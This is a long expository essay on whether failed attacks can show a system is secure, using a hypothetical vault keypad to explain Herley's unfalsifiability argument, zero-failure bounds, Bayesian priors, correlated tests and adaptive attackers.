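# What failed attacks show about security against adaptive adversaries

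## Can surviving attacks ever show that a system is secure?

Security testing means attacking a system on purpose to learn whether a malicious attacker could break it. Companies hire teams to break into their own networks, software firms pay outsiders to report flaws, cryptographers publish ciphers for their colleagues to crack, and machine-learning researchers feed their models inputs designed to make them misbehave. People roughly understand what a successful attack means, but failed attacks are harder to interpret. Even so, people routinely treat failed attacks as a reason for trust, such as when a cipher has gone unbroken for twenty years or a product has passed its audit.

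Physical testing offers limited guidance for testing security. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) contrasts a rope, whose tensile strength an engineer can calculate and then check by pulling on it, with computer systems, where few measurements of security predict anything reliably. An attacker, unlike a weight on a rope, also looks for the weakest point.

### One record, three claims

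A hypothetical bank has a vault with a keypad, and over two years the keypad's log records 1,000 unauthorized attempts to open it, all of which failed. The maker prints that number in its brochure. What can a buyer conclude from it?

An *attempt* is a single try at breaking a system, such as one code on a keypad, one input to a program or one query. A *campaign* is the whole effort of one attacker or team, made of many attempts that depend on each other. The 1,000 attempts could have come from 1,000 passers-by or from one burglar over a weekend, and the brochure would look the same. A *static test* runs through a fixed list of attacks chosen without regard to the defence under test. An *adaptive attacker* knows or learns how the defence works and chooses each attempt based on earlier results. Any verdict depends on a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access,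 and what resources they have. For example, a vault that resists anyone with a keypad and an hour may still be opened by someone with cutting gear and a long weekend.

Buyers draw at least three different claims from the brochure:

- No attack exists within the threat model. Nobody with the stated knowledge, access and budget could open the vault, whatever they tried.
- The next attacker is unlikely to succeed. There may be a way in, but whoever comes next will probably miss it.
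- Breaking in costs at least so much, in hours, money or computation: say, $50,000.

A vault can be secure in one of these senses but not in another. If it has a forgotten service code, an attack exists, even though the next hundred burglars may never guess the code. If a specialist can open it for $50,000, it is secure enough for $20,000 in cash but not for diamonds worth much more than $50,000.

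To see how failures bear on whether an attack exists, it helps to write belief as odds. The *prior odds* are the odds, before anyone looks at the log, that the vault is breakable within the threat model. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the log would be if the vault were breakable, divided by how probable it would be if the vault were not. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior odds*, the odds after looking. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys derived this form of Bayes' theorem in 1921, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) recounts. Suppose a buyer starts at 4 to 1 that the vault is breakable, and thinks a breakable vault would have come through these particular attempts half the time (an unbreakable one always does):

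posterior odds = 4 × (0.5 / 1) = 2

The buyer's probability that the system can be broken falls from 80% to 67%. The hard part is estimating the likelihood ratio of 0.5, which depends on how likely these attackers were to find a break if there was one. If they had almost no chance, the ratio is close to 1 and the attack log barely changes the buyer's estimate.

### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks the trouble goes deeper than weak attackers. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that no observation can establish the security of an arbitrary system, and then drew a consequence that people who accept this much tend to overlook. The steps are short:

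1. Call a thing secure if it will avoid bad outcomes. Herley does not need to say what a bad outcome is, only that people recognise one when it happens.
2. This definition reaches into the future and sets no end date. If someone predicts that a thief will guess a six-character bank password, a theft proves the prediction right, but no number of quiet years proves it wrong, since the theft may simply not have happened yet. So an observer can see a thing turn out insecure and can never see that a thing is secure.
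3. Now take a claim of necessity: "to be secure, a vault must have a time lock." Refuting it takes one secure vault without a time lock. Nobody can ever observe a secure vault, so nothing anyone observes will refute the claim, and the same goes for any other measure in place of the time lock.
4. Claims of sufficiency are different. One burgled vault with a time lock refutes "any vault with a time lock is secure". But whoever believes in a sufficient measure can go on to declare it necessary as well, and runs no extra risk of contradiction by doing so.

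Defences therefore accumulate, because people add them after new attacks but never have grounds to drop one after a quiet period. Herley says he used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute any of the usual advice about passwords. A person with 100 accounts who follows the rule of using a different password for each, with modest 40-bit passwords, has to remember 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley said the field took decades to discover that it had got passwords wrong, because its claims had cut it off from feedback.

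Herley considers some obvious ways around this problem. One could define security as meeting a set of design goals, which a tester can check, but attackers may find a way in that the goals don't cover. One could instead call a system secure if bad outcomes *cannot* happen, but that is no easier to observe than that they *will not* happen. Mathematical proof needs assumptions about attackers. Herley points out that the first successful attack exposes a mistaken assumption that attackers cannot do something, but nothing ever exposes a mistaken assumption that they can.

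The weaker claim that "this measure improves security" seems easier to test, since one can compare people who use the measure with people who don't, but its defenders can still argue for it if the two groups fare equally well. They can say that the measure may help only when an attack comes, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks, or that attackers may be using an easier route for now. They can also say that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a study would need to follow millions of users for several years to detect any difference. Herley proposes making defenders say in advance under what conditions the measure should make a visible difference, and holding them to it.

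The claim that tests can show a system is insecure but never that it is secure also has a formal version. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) sorts requirements into obligations, which demand that a system exhibit some behaviour, and prohibitions, which forbid some behaviour. "The vault opens for the manager's code" is an obligation, and one demonstration verifies it. "The vault opens for nobody else" is a prohibition, as most security requirements are. A tester who can only press keys sees a sample of the vault's behaviour, and the sample alone cannot show that the vault has no other behaviour. So black-box tests, which observe only inputs and outputs, can refute a prohibition but cannot verify one unless it is trivial. The paper's proof does not depend on the number of possible inputs, though that number may seem to explain Edsger Dijkstra's famous remark that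 testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

A year after Herley's paper, Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, extended the argument to criticise how security researchers reason. Deduction gives certainty about mathematical objects, while induction gives fallible generalisations about the world, and they found respected people conflating the two. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, for example, had written that only a formal model can show attacks on a scheme to be infeasible, since no measurement can. Herley and van Oorschot agree that no measurement can show this, but they deny that a formal model can, because its proof doesn't cover the real system that attackers face. Even "a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key" is either a tautology about length or an assumption that some attacker can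 search through 64 bits but not 128.

They also address the argument that security is a special case because it has, in Dan Geer's phrase, "sentient opponents". They answer that biological and military systems face opponents too, and that unscientific fields often claim to be unique. That seems a fair reply to anyone who wants an exemption from evidence. It is less useful to a buyer who wants to know what 1,000 failed attacks imply about an attacker who has studied them all.

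### What the argument leaves standing

In Schneier (2016), *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the thesis "both true and not true". He agreed with it about cryptography, where the most anyone can say for a cipher is that clever people have spent a long time failing to break it, and nobody knows what a cleverer person with more time would manage. But he thought people could still estimate and compare the cost-effectiveness of defences, with difficulty. A reader named Lawrence D'Oliveiro commented under the post that absence of evidence is evidence of absence "if you've looked".

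If these attempts had any chance of opening a breakable vault, the likelihood ratio for a clean log is below 1, so a clean log lowers the odds that the vault is breakable. Those odds fall to zero only if a breakable vault could not have produced a clean log. Herley's argument explains why nobody can claim a ratio of zero for an arbitrary system, but it gives no reason to think that the ratio is 1.

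Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object to using falsification as the standard of evidence. They argue that it is a relic of a school of philosophy that later work has largely modified or rejected, and that biologists and sociologists do well with other kinds of evidence, especially explanations of how a mechanism works. They have a point. A locksmith who has taken the vault door apart and can explain why no wrong code moves the bolt has a reason for confidence that no number of failed attacks can supply. They also doubt that refutations are as clear-cut as Herley and van Oorschot suppose, because who is authorised to do what is a policy decision. If the deputy manager opens the vault at night with a borrowed code, whether that counts as a break depends on the threat model, which should be written down beforehand.

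So how do the brochure's three claims fare? "No attack exists" is just the sort of open-ended statement Herley had in mind, and failures can support it without ever establishing it. "The next attacker is unlikely to succeed" partly escapes him, because his result about predictions holds only where nobody specifies an interval. "Nobody will open this vault before the end of next year" is a claim that a year of waiting can test. What it needs instead is the assumption that future attackers resemble past ones. (If the attempts were random and independent, 1,000 failures would cap the break rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence; burglars are neither.)

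"Breaking in costs at least $50,000" means that no cheaper attack exists, so a single cheaper break-in refutes it, just as any break-in refutes "no attack exists". The claim is attractive because it quantifies security. Measuring security by effort is an old idea. At a 1996 computer-assurance meeting, two researchers from Chalmers University of Technology reported that they had set students to break into a system, and that the breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution with an expected value of four hours (*Conference Report*, 1996). They could estimate the effort required because the students got in. Failed attacks alone show only that those attackers' effort was not enough.

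Marcel Böhme, who works on automated software testing, has built a research programme on Herley's premise. His *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) begins with that year's Pwn2Own hacking contest, where one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Böhme concludes that we should assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. He proposes a loop of building a defence, finding an attack that beats it, working out exactly why the defence failed, repairing it against the most general version of that attack, and then looking for the next attack. He would include even formal proofs in this loop, by attacking the assumptions behind them.

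Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, adds that security is a matter of degree, measured by what an attack costs. He argues that researchers should report "our failure to find counterexamples" rather than the effectiveness of their defences. Such failures are evidence of security only if somebody had a reason to try, so a product with many published flaws may be safer than one with none. By the same reasoning, if a bug bounty attracts no successful attack, he treats the sum on offer as a lower bound on the system's security. This is sound advice for running a security team, but it postpones the question of what failed attacks show. The search stops when nobody can find another counterexample at reasonable cost, and the team must then judge its record of failed attacks by asking how hard anyone looked.

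### When the list of attacks has an end

Herley's argument is about arbitrary systems with an open future. Close off both and failures can add up to proof. Suppose the vault's maker says it deleted the factory service code before delivery, while a former technician insists that one four-digit code still works. There are *n* = 10,000 codes, and each is as likely as any other to be the survivor. If the technician is right, the chance that *k* different codes all fail is (*n* − *k*)/*n*. If the maker is right, the chance is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − *k*/*n*, and from even prior odds the search goes like this:

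| Different codes tried, all failing | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a working code remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 9,000 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 9,900 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

The brochure's 1,000 attempts, even if all different, hardly change the odds. The philosopher C. D. Broad found a general form of this problem in 1918. Suppose we have no idea how many of the *n* = 10,000 codes work, and treat every number from 0 to 10,000 as equally likely. After *k* different codes fail, the probability that none works is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), or about 10% after 1,000 failures. With this kind of prior, a general law becomes probable only once someone has checked nearly every case.

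Wrinch and Jeffreys answered Broad by giving the law itself a fixed share of the prior probability, however many cases there are. If "no code works" gets half, and the other half is spread evenly over all the possible numbers of working codes from 1 to 10,000, the likelihood ratio becomes (*n* − *k*)/(*n*(*k* + 1)). After 1,000 failures it is 0.0009, which makes it all but certain that no code works. This is a thousand times smaller than the 0.9 in the table because the technician alleged exactly one working code, while nearly all of the spread-out half describes vaults with hundreds or thousands, and 1,000 tries would almost surely have hit one of those. A run of failures is therefore strong evidence that a system doesn't have many holes, but very weak evidence that it doesn't have the single hole an attacker needs.

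Even the complete search relies on facts that nobody can learn by typing codes. The keypad must treat the same code the same way every time. If it silently ignores all input for an hour after three wrong entries, most of the 10,000 failures don't show that those codes were wrong. The correct code must also stay the same throughout the search. Finally, the list of codes must be complete. Torabi Dashti and Basin point out that black-box testing cannot establish this by itself. The tester must know from another source, such as the wiring, that the keypad accepts only four-digit codes.

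For most systems, nobody can write a complete list of possible attacks. A burglar may drill the hinges or bribe the manager. Böhme collects software cases where the list left out a kind of attack that nobody had thought of. In 2013 researchers proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does not leak information between the programs it keeps apart. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. The Spectre attack appeared four years later. It recovers secrets from slight differences in how long a processor takes, which the proof did not cover. Android's Markup tool, which Google introduced in 2018, let people crop a credit card number out of a picture but left the cropped part in the file, and researchers did not notice until 2023. Testing can also miss familiar kinds of attack. Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions, went through years of fuzzing (automated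 testing with generated inputs) before a person reading the code found a one-line division by zero that could crash it.

Trying an input once does not rule it out either, because the same input may work on a different day. Real systems carry hidden state from earlier inputs, behave differently from run to run and contain branches that no outsider can see. For these reasons, the National Academies consider it unreliable to extrapolate from even the most carefully chosen test cases. In the search for the service code, *k*/*n* measured progress, but for the vault as a whole there is no total number of possible attacks to use as *n*. The untried attacks also differ from the tried ones. Every untried code was as good a candidate as the one before it, but a burglar who knows that 1,000 codes have failed may well leave the keypad alone and try the hinges, where the log records no attempts.

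## What would the count show if attacks were random, independent trials?

A log of keypad attempts is hard to interpret when a burglar can give up on the keypad and try the hinges. Counting failures works best when attackers can't adapt like this. In the simplest case, every attacker draws an attack at random from the same fixed pool, tries it and puts it back. A fraction *p* of the draws open the vault, nobody learns from earlier draws, and the log records every opening. These conditions favor the claim in the maker's brochure about as much as any could, and under them 1,000 failures with no openings support a specific upper bound on *p*.

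### The zero-failure bound

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. If one attempt in a hundred worked, a run of 1,000 failures would turn up about once in 23,000 such tests. If one in a thousand worked, it would turn up 37% of the time. So the log all but excludes a break rate of 1%, but fits a rate of 0.1% quite comfortably. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would have produced a clean log 5% of the time:

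(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For 1,000 attempts this gives 0.299%. This is the *zero-failure bound*: the highest break rate still compatible, at a stated confidence (here 95%), with having seen no break in *N* independent trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *N* the bound is close to 3/*N*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

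Eypasch and colleagues (1995) used the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to warn surgeons about their own clean records. They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The data were still compatible with such injuries in 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series. Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculating that it takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers to exclude a 1% rate of harmful answers.

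The 95% means that if the vault's break rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of tests this long would end without a break. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.3%. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate of how likely each rate was before the test.

When a test does produce a few breaks, the standard tool is the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its upper limit is the break rate at which seeing the observed number of breaks or fewer would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which seeing that number or more would have a 2.5% probability. It is called "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, which is very inaccurate near zero. With no breaks in 1,000 attempts, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/1,000), or 0.37%. That is higher than the one-sided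 95% limit of 0.30% because half of the interval's allowance for error is set aside for rates below the lower limit, and no rate can be below zero. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that the "95%" interval then really gives 97.5% confidence. Two testers can therefore correctly report different bounds from the same log.

Whether a 0.3% break rate is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A vault with a break rate of exactly 0.3% would more likely than not open within 231 random attempts. If the vault allows only ten attempts a year, the same rate means about a 3% chance of a break-in per year. For software that answers a million queries a day, a bound of 0.3% per query gives almost no assurance.

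### Laplace's rule and the choice of prior

A buyer may prefer to ask directly how likely the next attempt is to succeed. Pierre-Simon Laplace took up a question of this form in the eighteenth century, asking how sure one may be that the sun will rise tomorrow given that it always has. He treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After *N* failures, the probability density of *p* is then (N + 1)(1 − p)^N, and its average, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, is

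1 / (N + 2)

After 1,000 failures, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at about 0.1%. With the same uniform prior, the chance that *N* failures are followed by another *N* is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), or just over one half. Even if attackers were random, a buyer who reasons like Laplace should expect a run of failures to double in length only about half the time.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) showed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that no prior, including Laplace's, is neutral when there are zero events. Statisticians describe several priors as uninformative, and these give nearly the same answer when there is plenty of data but different answers when the record is clean. For the vault, Laplace's uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the attack success rate is below 0.30%. The equally respectable Jeffreys prior lowers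 that limit to 0.19%, and other symmetrical priors can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

Winkler and colleagues' remedy is to use prior knowledge. In their example, 167 patients receive a new X-ray contrast agent and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and someone who expects the new one to be broadly similar gets an upper bound of 0.11%.

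They also show that a cautious bound can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gives 5.3%. The bound is higher than their estimate, so it makes the disorder look about a third as likely.

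The prior matters even more when the buyer asks whether the vault has any flaw at all. Laplace's prior cannot answer this, because it gives zero probability to *p* being exactly zero. The buyer can instead give perfection its own share of the prior, as Wrinch and Jeffreys did for the law. Suppose the buyer gives "perfect" a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other half evenly over all break rates. A flawed vault then survives *N* attempts with an average probability of 1/(N + 1), so 1,000 failures raise the probability of perfection to 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. Even a buyer who was 99% sure that the vault was flawed would become 91% sure that it is perfect.

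Hardly anyone in security would accept that conclusion. As in the search for the service code, the even spread assumes that any flaw is probably easy to hit. It puts only a thousandth of its weight on vaults with a break rate below 1 in 1,000. A more realistic buyer might consider each tenfold range of break rates equally likely, down to 1 in 100 million, so that a flaw is as likely to have a break rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

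| If the vault has a flaw, its break rate is … | Chance that a flawed vault survives 1,000 attempts | Probability of "perfect", starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything from 0 to 1, evenly spread | 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% |
| evenly spread over the powers of ten from 1 in 100 million up to 1 | 59% | 63% | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 50% | 1.0% |

The log of failed attacks is the same in every row. The rows differ in how easily an attack would have exposed a flaw, and the log contains no information about that.

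### How far testing can go

Safety engineers faced the limits of counting when they began using software to control aircraft and reactors. They study accidental malfunctions, for which the assumption of random trials is much more reasonable than it is for burglary. Two papers from 1993 showed that even for these malfunctions, a feasible amount of testing can't show that software is as reliable as such systems require.

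*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. That limit amounts to one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would need to last three times as long to support the requirement with 95% confidence.

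Testing can take much less time for systems that rarely have to act. If a program receives one input a day in service and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A lock that allows few attempts benefits from the same arithmetic. But flight controls take ten or more inputs a second in service, so testing at that speed saves no time.

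The very low failure rates calculated for redundant systems depend on the assumption that their parts fail independently. Suppose three teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version errs once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two versions will err together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, that probability could be anything from zero to about 1%. Independence is hard to defend. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Multiplying the break rates of three locks on a vault relies on the same assumption,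 which is false if a burglar can open all three with the manager's keys.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through prior belief. Suppose malfunctions arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The chance of *t₀* clean hours is e^(−λt₀). If the observer treats all values of λ as equally plausible beforehand, the density of λ after the test is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over that density gives

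t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half, which is Laplace's result with hours in place of attempts. An observer with no other information must therefore watch a billion trouble-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is "rather unrealistic", so they also asked what an assessor would have to believe before a test in order to be satisfied after it. They assumed that the system must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and that it had run for 1,000 hours without failing. In their examples, the assessor had to start with a 46% or 50% chance that the system would last a million hours, so the test contributed almost nothing.

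The prior belief might come from the maker's track record. If a method has succeeded in *n* projects out of *n*, Laplace's rule gives the next project a chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten unbroken vaults in a row, that chance would be 11/12, or 92%, far below the confidence that a one-in-a-billion requirement needs. Combining a good track record with a clean test helps only modestly. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which assessors may never assume that safety-critical software does better than one failure in 10,000 demands, and they recommend designing plants and aircraft so that nobody has to rely on software being more reliable than that.

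### Assuming the worst about the prior

When the result depends heavily on a prior that nobody can fully justify, an assessor can commit to a few beliefs and be pessimistic about the rest. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced this approach, conservative Bayesian inference, in 2011. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe how it works in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The assessor states, for example, how confident they are that the system meets an engineering target. The method then finds the prior, among all those consistent with this statement, that gives the least support to the final claim.

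Take a buyer who is 90% confident that the vault's break rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and who wants to know whether it is at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst prior, the good vaults only just meet the target, with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and the bad ones are a hair above 1 in 1,000. The clean log then multiplies the odds by

(0.9999 / 0.999)^1,000 ≈ 2.5

The buyer's confidence rises from 90% to 96%. A buyer who started at 50% reaches 71%, and one who started at 1% reaches 2.4%. With Laplace's uniform spread, the same 1,000 failed attacks multiplied the odds of perfection by 1,001. The two calculations answer slightly different questions, but most of the gap comes from the uniform spread's assumption that flaws are easy to hit.

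Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo applied the method in 2013 to the chance of getting through a further run of demands without a malfunction, and Salako and Muhammad gave a general solution in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). For the buyer who starts out 90% confident of the 1-in-10,000 target, their formula gives at least an 88% chance that the next 1,000 attempts all fail. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief goes to a vault with a break rate of about 1 in 1,200, which has a fair chance of surviving the first 1,000 attempts but is still a real danger in the next 1,000. A wide-open vault is not the worst case because the log has already made it very unlikely.

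Salako and Muhammad stress that whether a prior is conservative in this sense depends on the question, since the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. Winkler and colleagues found the same problem in the screening test. The method also doesn't help a buyer who has no justified belief to begin with. Salako and Zhao conclude that operational testing is futile below a certain level of initial confidence. In 2019, Zhao, David Flynn and others reached a similar conclusion about some attempts to prove self-driving cars safe by road testing.

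### When 1,000 attempts are not 1,000 trials

So far each attempt has counted as a fresh draw. If the attempts come in batches, such as 50 from each of 20 burglars who each stick to a favourite trick, the later attempts in a batch mostly repeat the earlier ones. Survey statisticians, who have the same trouble when they interview several people in one household, correct for it with the *design effect*:

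1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials in each batch and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same batch, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always agree. Dividing *N* by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With *m* = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 93 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3.2%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 20, one per burglar, and the bound is 14%. If all 1,000 attempts came from one burglar repeating one trick, they amount to a single trial, which excludes only break rates above 95%.

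These are approximations, because the design effect describes how much an average varies, not the chance of seeing no successes at all. A bigger problem is estimating ρ. Statisticians normally do this by checking whether successes cluster, which is impossible when the log contains none. The tester has to get ρ from another source, such as knowledge of who the burglars were and what they tried.

If assessors doubt that tests are independent, a long run without failures can eventually lower their confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modelled assessors who wanted to show that a reactor's protection system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and who allowed a 5% chance that successive test results were positively correlated. As the number of tests without a failure grew, the assessors'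 conservative confidence at first followed the calculation that assumes independence, then levelled off and eventually fell towards zero.

A long run of tests without a malfunction can lower an assessor's confidence in a system. If the tests are independent, a system that is good but not faultless should malfunction sooner or later, but if every test simply repeats the result of the first, a clean run of any length is as likely as one clean test. A longer clean run therefore better fits the hypothesis that the tests were all alike, perhaps because they were too easy or because the testers were missing the malfunctions. Salako and Zhao found that in some scenarios an assessor should trust a system more after seeing a few malfunctions than after seeing none. This decline in confidence is less of a worry for an assessor who gives some probability to the software having no faults, since a faultless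 system can explain an endless clean run as well as flawed testing can.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The buyer has to accept four assumptions to treat the 0.3% bound as a forecast about the vault. An attacker who learns from each failure undermines most of them, but they can also fail when there is no attacker.

- The trials are independent. Once *p* is known, the result of one attempt tells nobody anything about the next.
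- The break rate is constant. The thousandth attempt has the same chance as the first, and the vault has not changed in between. If the rate varies over time, as Butler and Finelli point out, the tester has to estimate a whole curve instead of one number, and that takes even more testing.
- Future trials come from the same pool as past ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert test results from one environment into a prediction for a different one.
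- Somebody notices every success. If the bank would detect only half of all break-ins, the log limits the rate of detected break-ins to 0.3%, and the true rate could be 0.6%. If a burglar can copy the documents inside and lock up again without leaving a trace, the log sets no limit on that kind of break-in at all.

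## What changes when the attacker learns from each failure?

A burglar who learns from failure does not draw every attempt from the same pool, so the 0.3% bound no longer describes the burglar's chances. How far off the bound is depends on how much the burglar learns from each failure. This can be almost nothing or almost everything, and the bank's log may look the same in both cases.

### Fifty failures on two keypads

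Suppose the vault's maker sells two keypads that each take a six-digit code. The whole-code keypad waits for all six digits, then either opens the door or doesn't. A burglar may need to try all one million codes. The digit-by-digit keypad checks each digit as the burglar presses it. It clicks faintly and moves to the next position only when the digit is correct. Each position takes at most ten presses, so the burglar can open the door within 60.

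Now suppose each keypad's log shows fifty tries with the door still shut. (A try is a full code on the whole-code keypad and a single press on the other.) On the whole-code keypad, the burglar has ruled out 0.005% of the codes. On the digit-by-digit keypad, the burglar knows at least five of the six digits and will be inside within ten more presses. If all codes are equally likely, the chances develop like this:

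| Tries so far, door still shut | Chance of opening within the next ten tries: whole-code | Digit-by-digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.001% | 34% |
| 30 | 0.001% | 77% |
| 40 | 0.001% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 100% |

So on the digit-by-digit keypad, a longer run of failures means a break-in is closer. The formulas for independent trials don't account for this. After fifty failures, the zero-failure bound is 5.8% per try, and Laplace's rule gives the next try a 1 in 52 chance of success. The actual chance is about one in a million on the whole-code keypad and 40% on the digit-by-digit one. Software can leak partial answers too, for instance by taking slightly longer to reject a password whose first letters are right.

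Even when a keypad checks only the whole code, an attacker learns from each failure that the code she tried is wrong. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) describes an attacker who has tried *m* of *n* possible passwords without success. She could sell her list of failures to another attacker, who could then expect to get in with less work. As *m* approaches *n*, the list becomes worth almost as much as the password.

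Someone buying a vault needs to know what burglars learned from each failed attempt, as well as how many attempts failed. The bank's log may omit most of that learning. If a burglar buys the same model and practises at home, the bank doesn't record those failures, and the first attempt in its log may be the one that works.

### Why clean tests need not bound real attacks

Learning is only one reason real attacks differ from test attacks. Suppose testers draw their attacks from a probability distribution *Q*, and a real attacker draws from a distribution *P*. If *B* is the set of attacks that work, the testers' break rate is *Q(B)* and the attacker's is *P(B)*. If *N* independent draws from *Q* all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*N* on *Q(B)*.

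This puts no limit on *P(B)*. If the only attacks that work are those in a set *A* that the testers never draw, then *Q(A)* = 0 and every test will come back clean, however large *N* is. An attacker who uses only attacks from *A* will still succeed every time. Drawing from *A* once in a million tests hardly helps, because a run of a thousand tests will still come back entirely clean 99.9% of the time.

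To get a bound on *P(B)*, the tester needs an assumption that links the two distributions. For example, suppose the attacker is never more than *c* times as likely as the testers to choose any particular attack:

P(a) ≤ c × Q(a) for every attack *a*, so P(B) ≤ c × Q(B)

With 1,000 clean tests and *c* = 10, the attacker's break rate is at most about 3%. Once *c* passes 334, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. If the testers enter random six-digit codes and the burglar has found the right code on a note under the manager's desk, *c* is a million. The testers would then need about three million clean tries to bring the bound down to 100%, and they would almost certainly hit the code before then.

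Littlewood and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone can put a number on *c* for attackers who invent new methods. They write that the attacker's role is sometimes "to invent that which has not been thought of". An attacker also gives up on approaches that seem exhausted, and attacks that nobody had imagined become more likely as she gets to know the system. They conclude that security never has the fixed pattern of use that reliability estimates depend on.

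They did not think this ruled out using probability. An owner who meets an unforeseen attack is in much the same position as an engineer who meets an unforeseen input, and engineers cope with those. But the probabilities have to express somebody's beliefs, and those differ because people know different things. An owner might know every flaw in the vault without knowing which attacks will come, while the attacker knows what she will try but not whether it will work.

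### Effort instead of time

Reliability engineers plot failures against time. Littlewood and colleagues wanted a similar measure for security, "the ability of the system to resist attack", but found that time was usually the wrong variable. A vault can stay shut for a century because nobody attacks it, so its years without a break-in don't measure how well it resists burglars. The time that matters is the time an attacker spends on the attack, and she may spend it away from the vault, studying plans or practising on another model. Some attacks take hardly any time. Whether a bribe works depends on its size, and someone who plants a secret flaw in a system does the work before the system is in use.

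They therefore replaced time with effort, which covers the attacker's money and hours and also allows for skill and experience. Let *E* be the effort an attacker spends before the first break. The *security function* is the probability that the system survives more than a given amount of effort *e*:

R(e) = P(E > e)

If R(100 hours) = 0.7, the system has a 70% chance of withstanding 100 hours of attack. The *hazard rate* is

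h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

where *f* is the probability density of *E*. It measures how likely a break is during the next small unit of effort, given that there has been none so far. This is the quantity that matters to a buyer with a clean record, who already knows that the vault has survived and wants to know how dangerous the next hour of attack is.

Owners usually want to know how many years a system will withstand attack. To estimate that, they need to know how much effort a breach takes and how much effort attackers will make each year. The second amount varies with the owner and the value of what the system protects. Littlewood and colleagues treated the two questions separately because resistance to a given amount of effort seemed to them more like a property of the system itself.

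### Does the hazard fall or rise?

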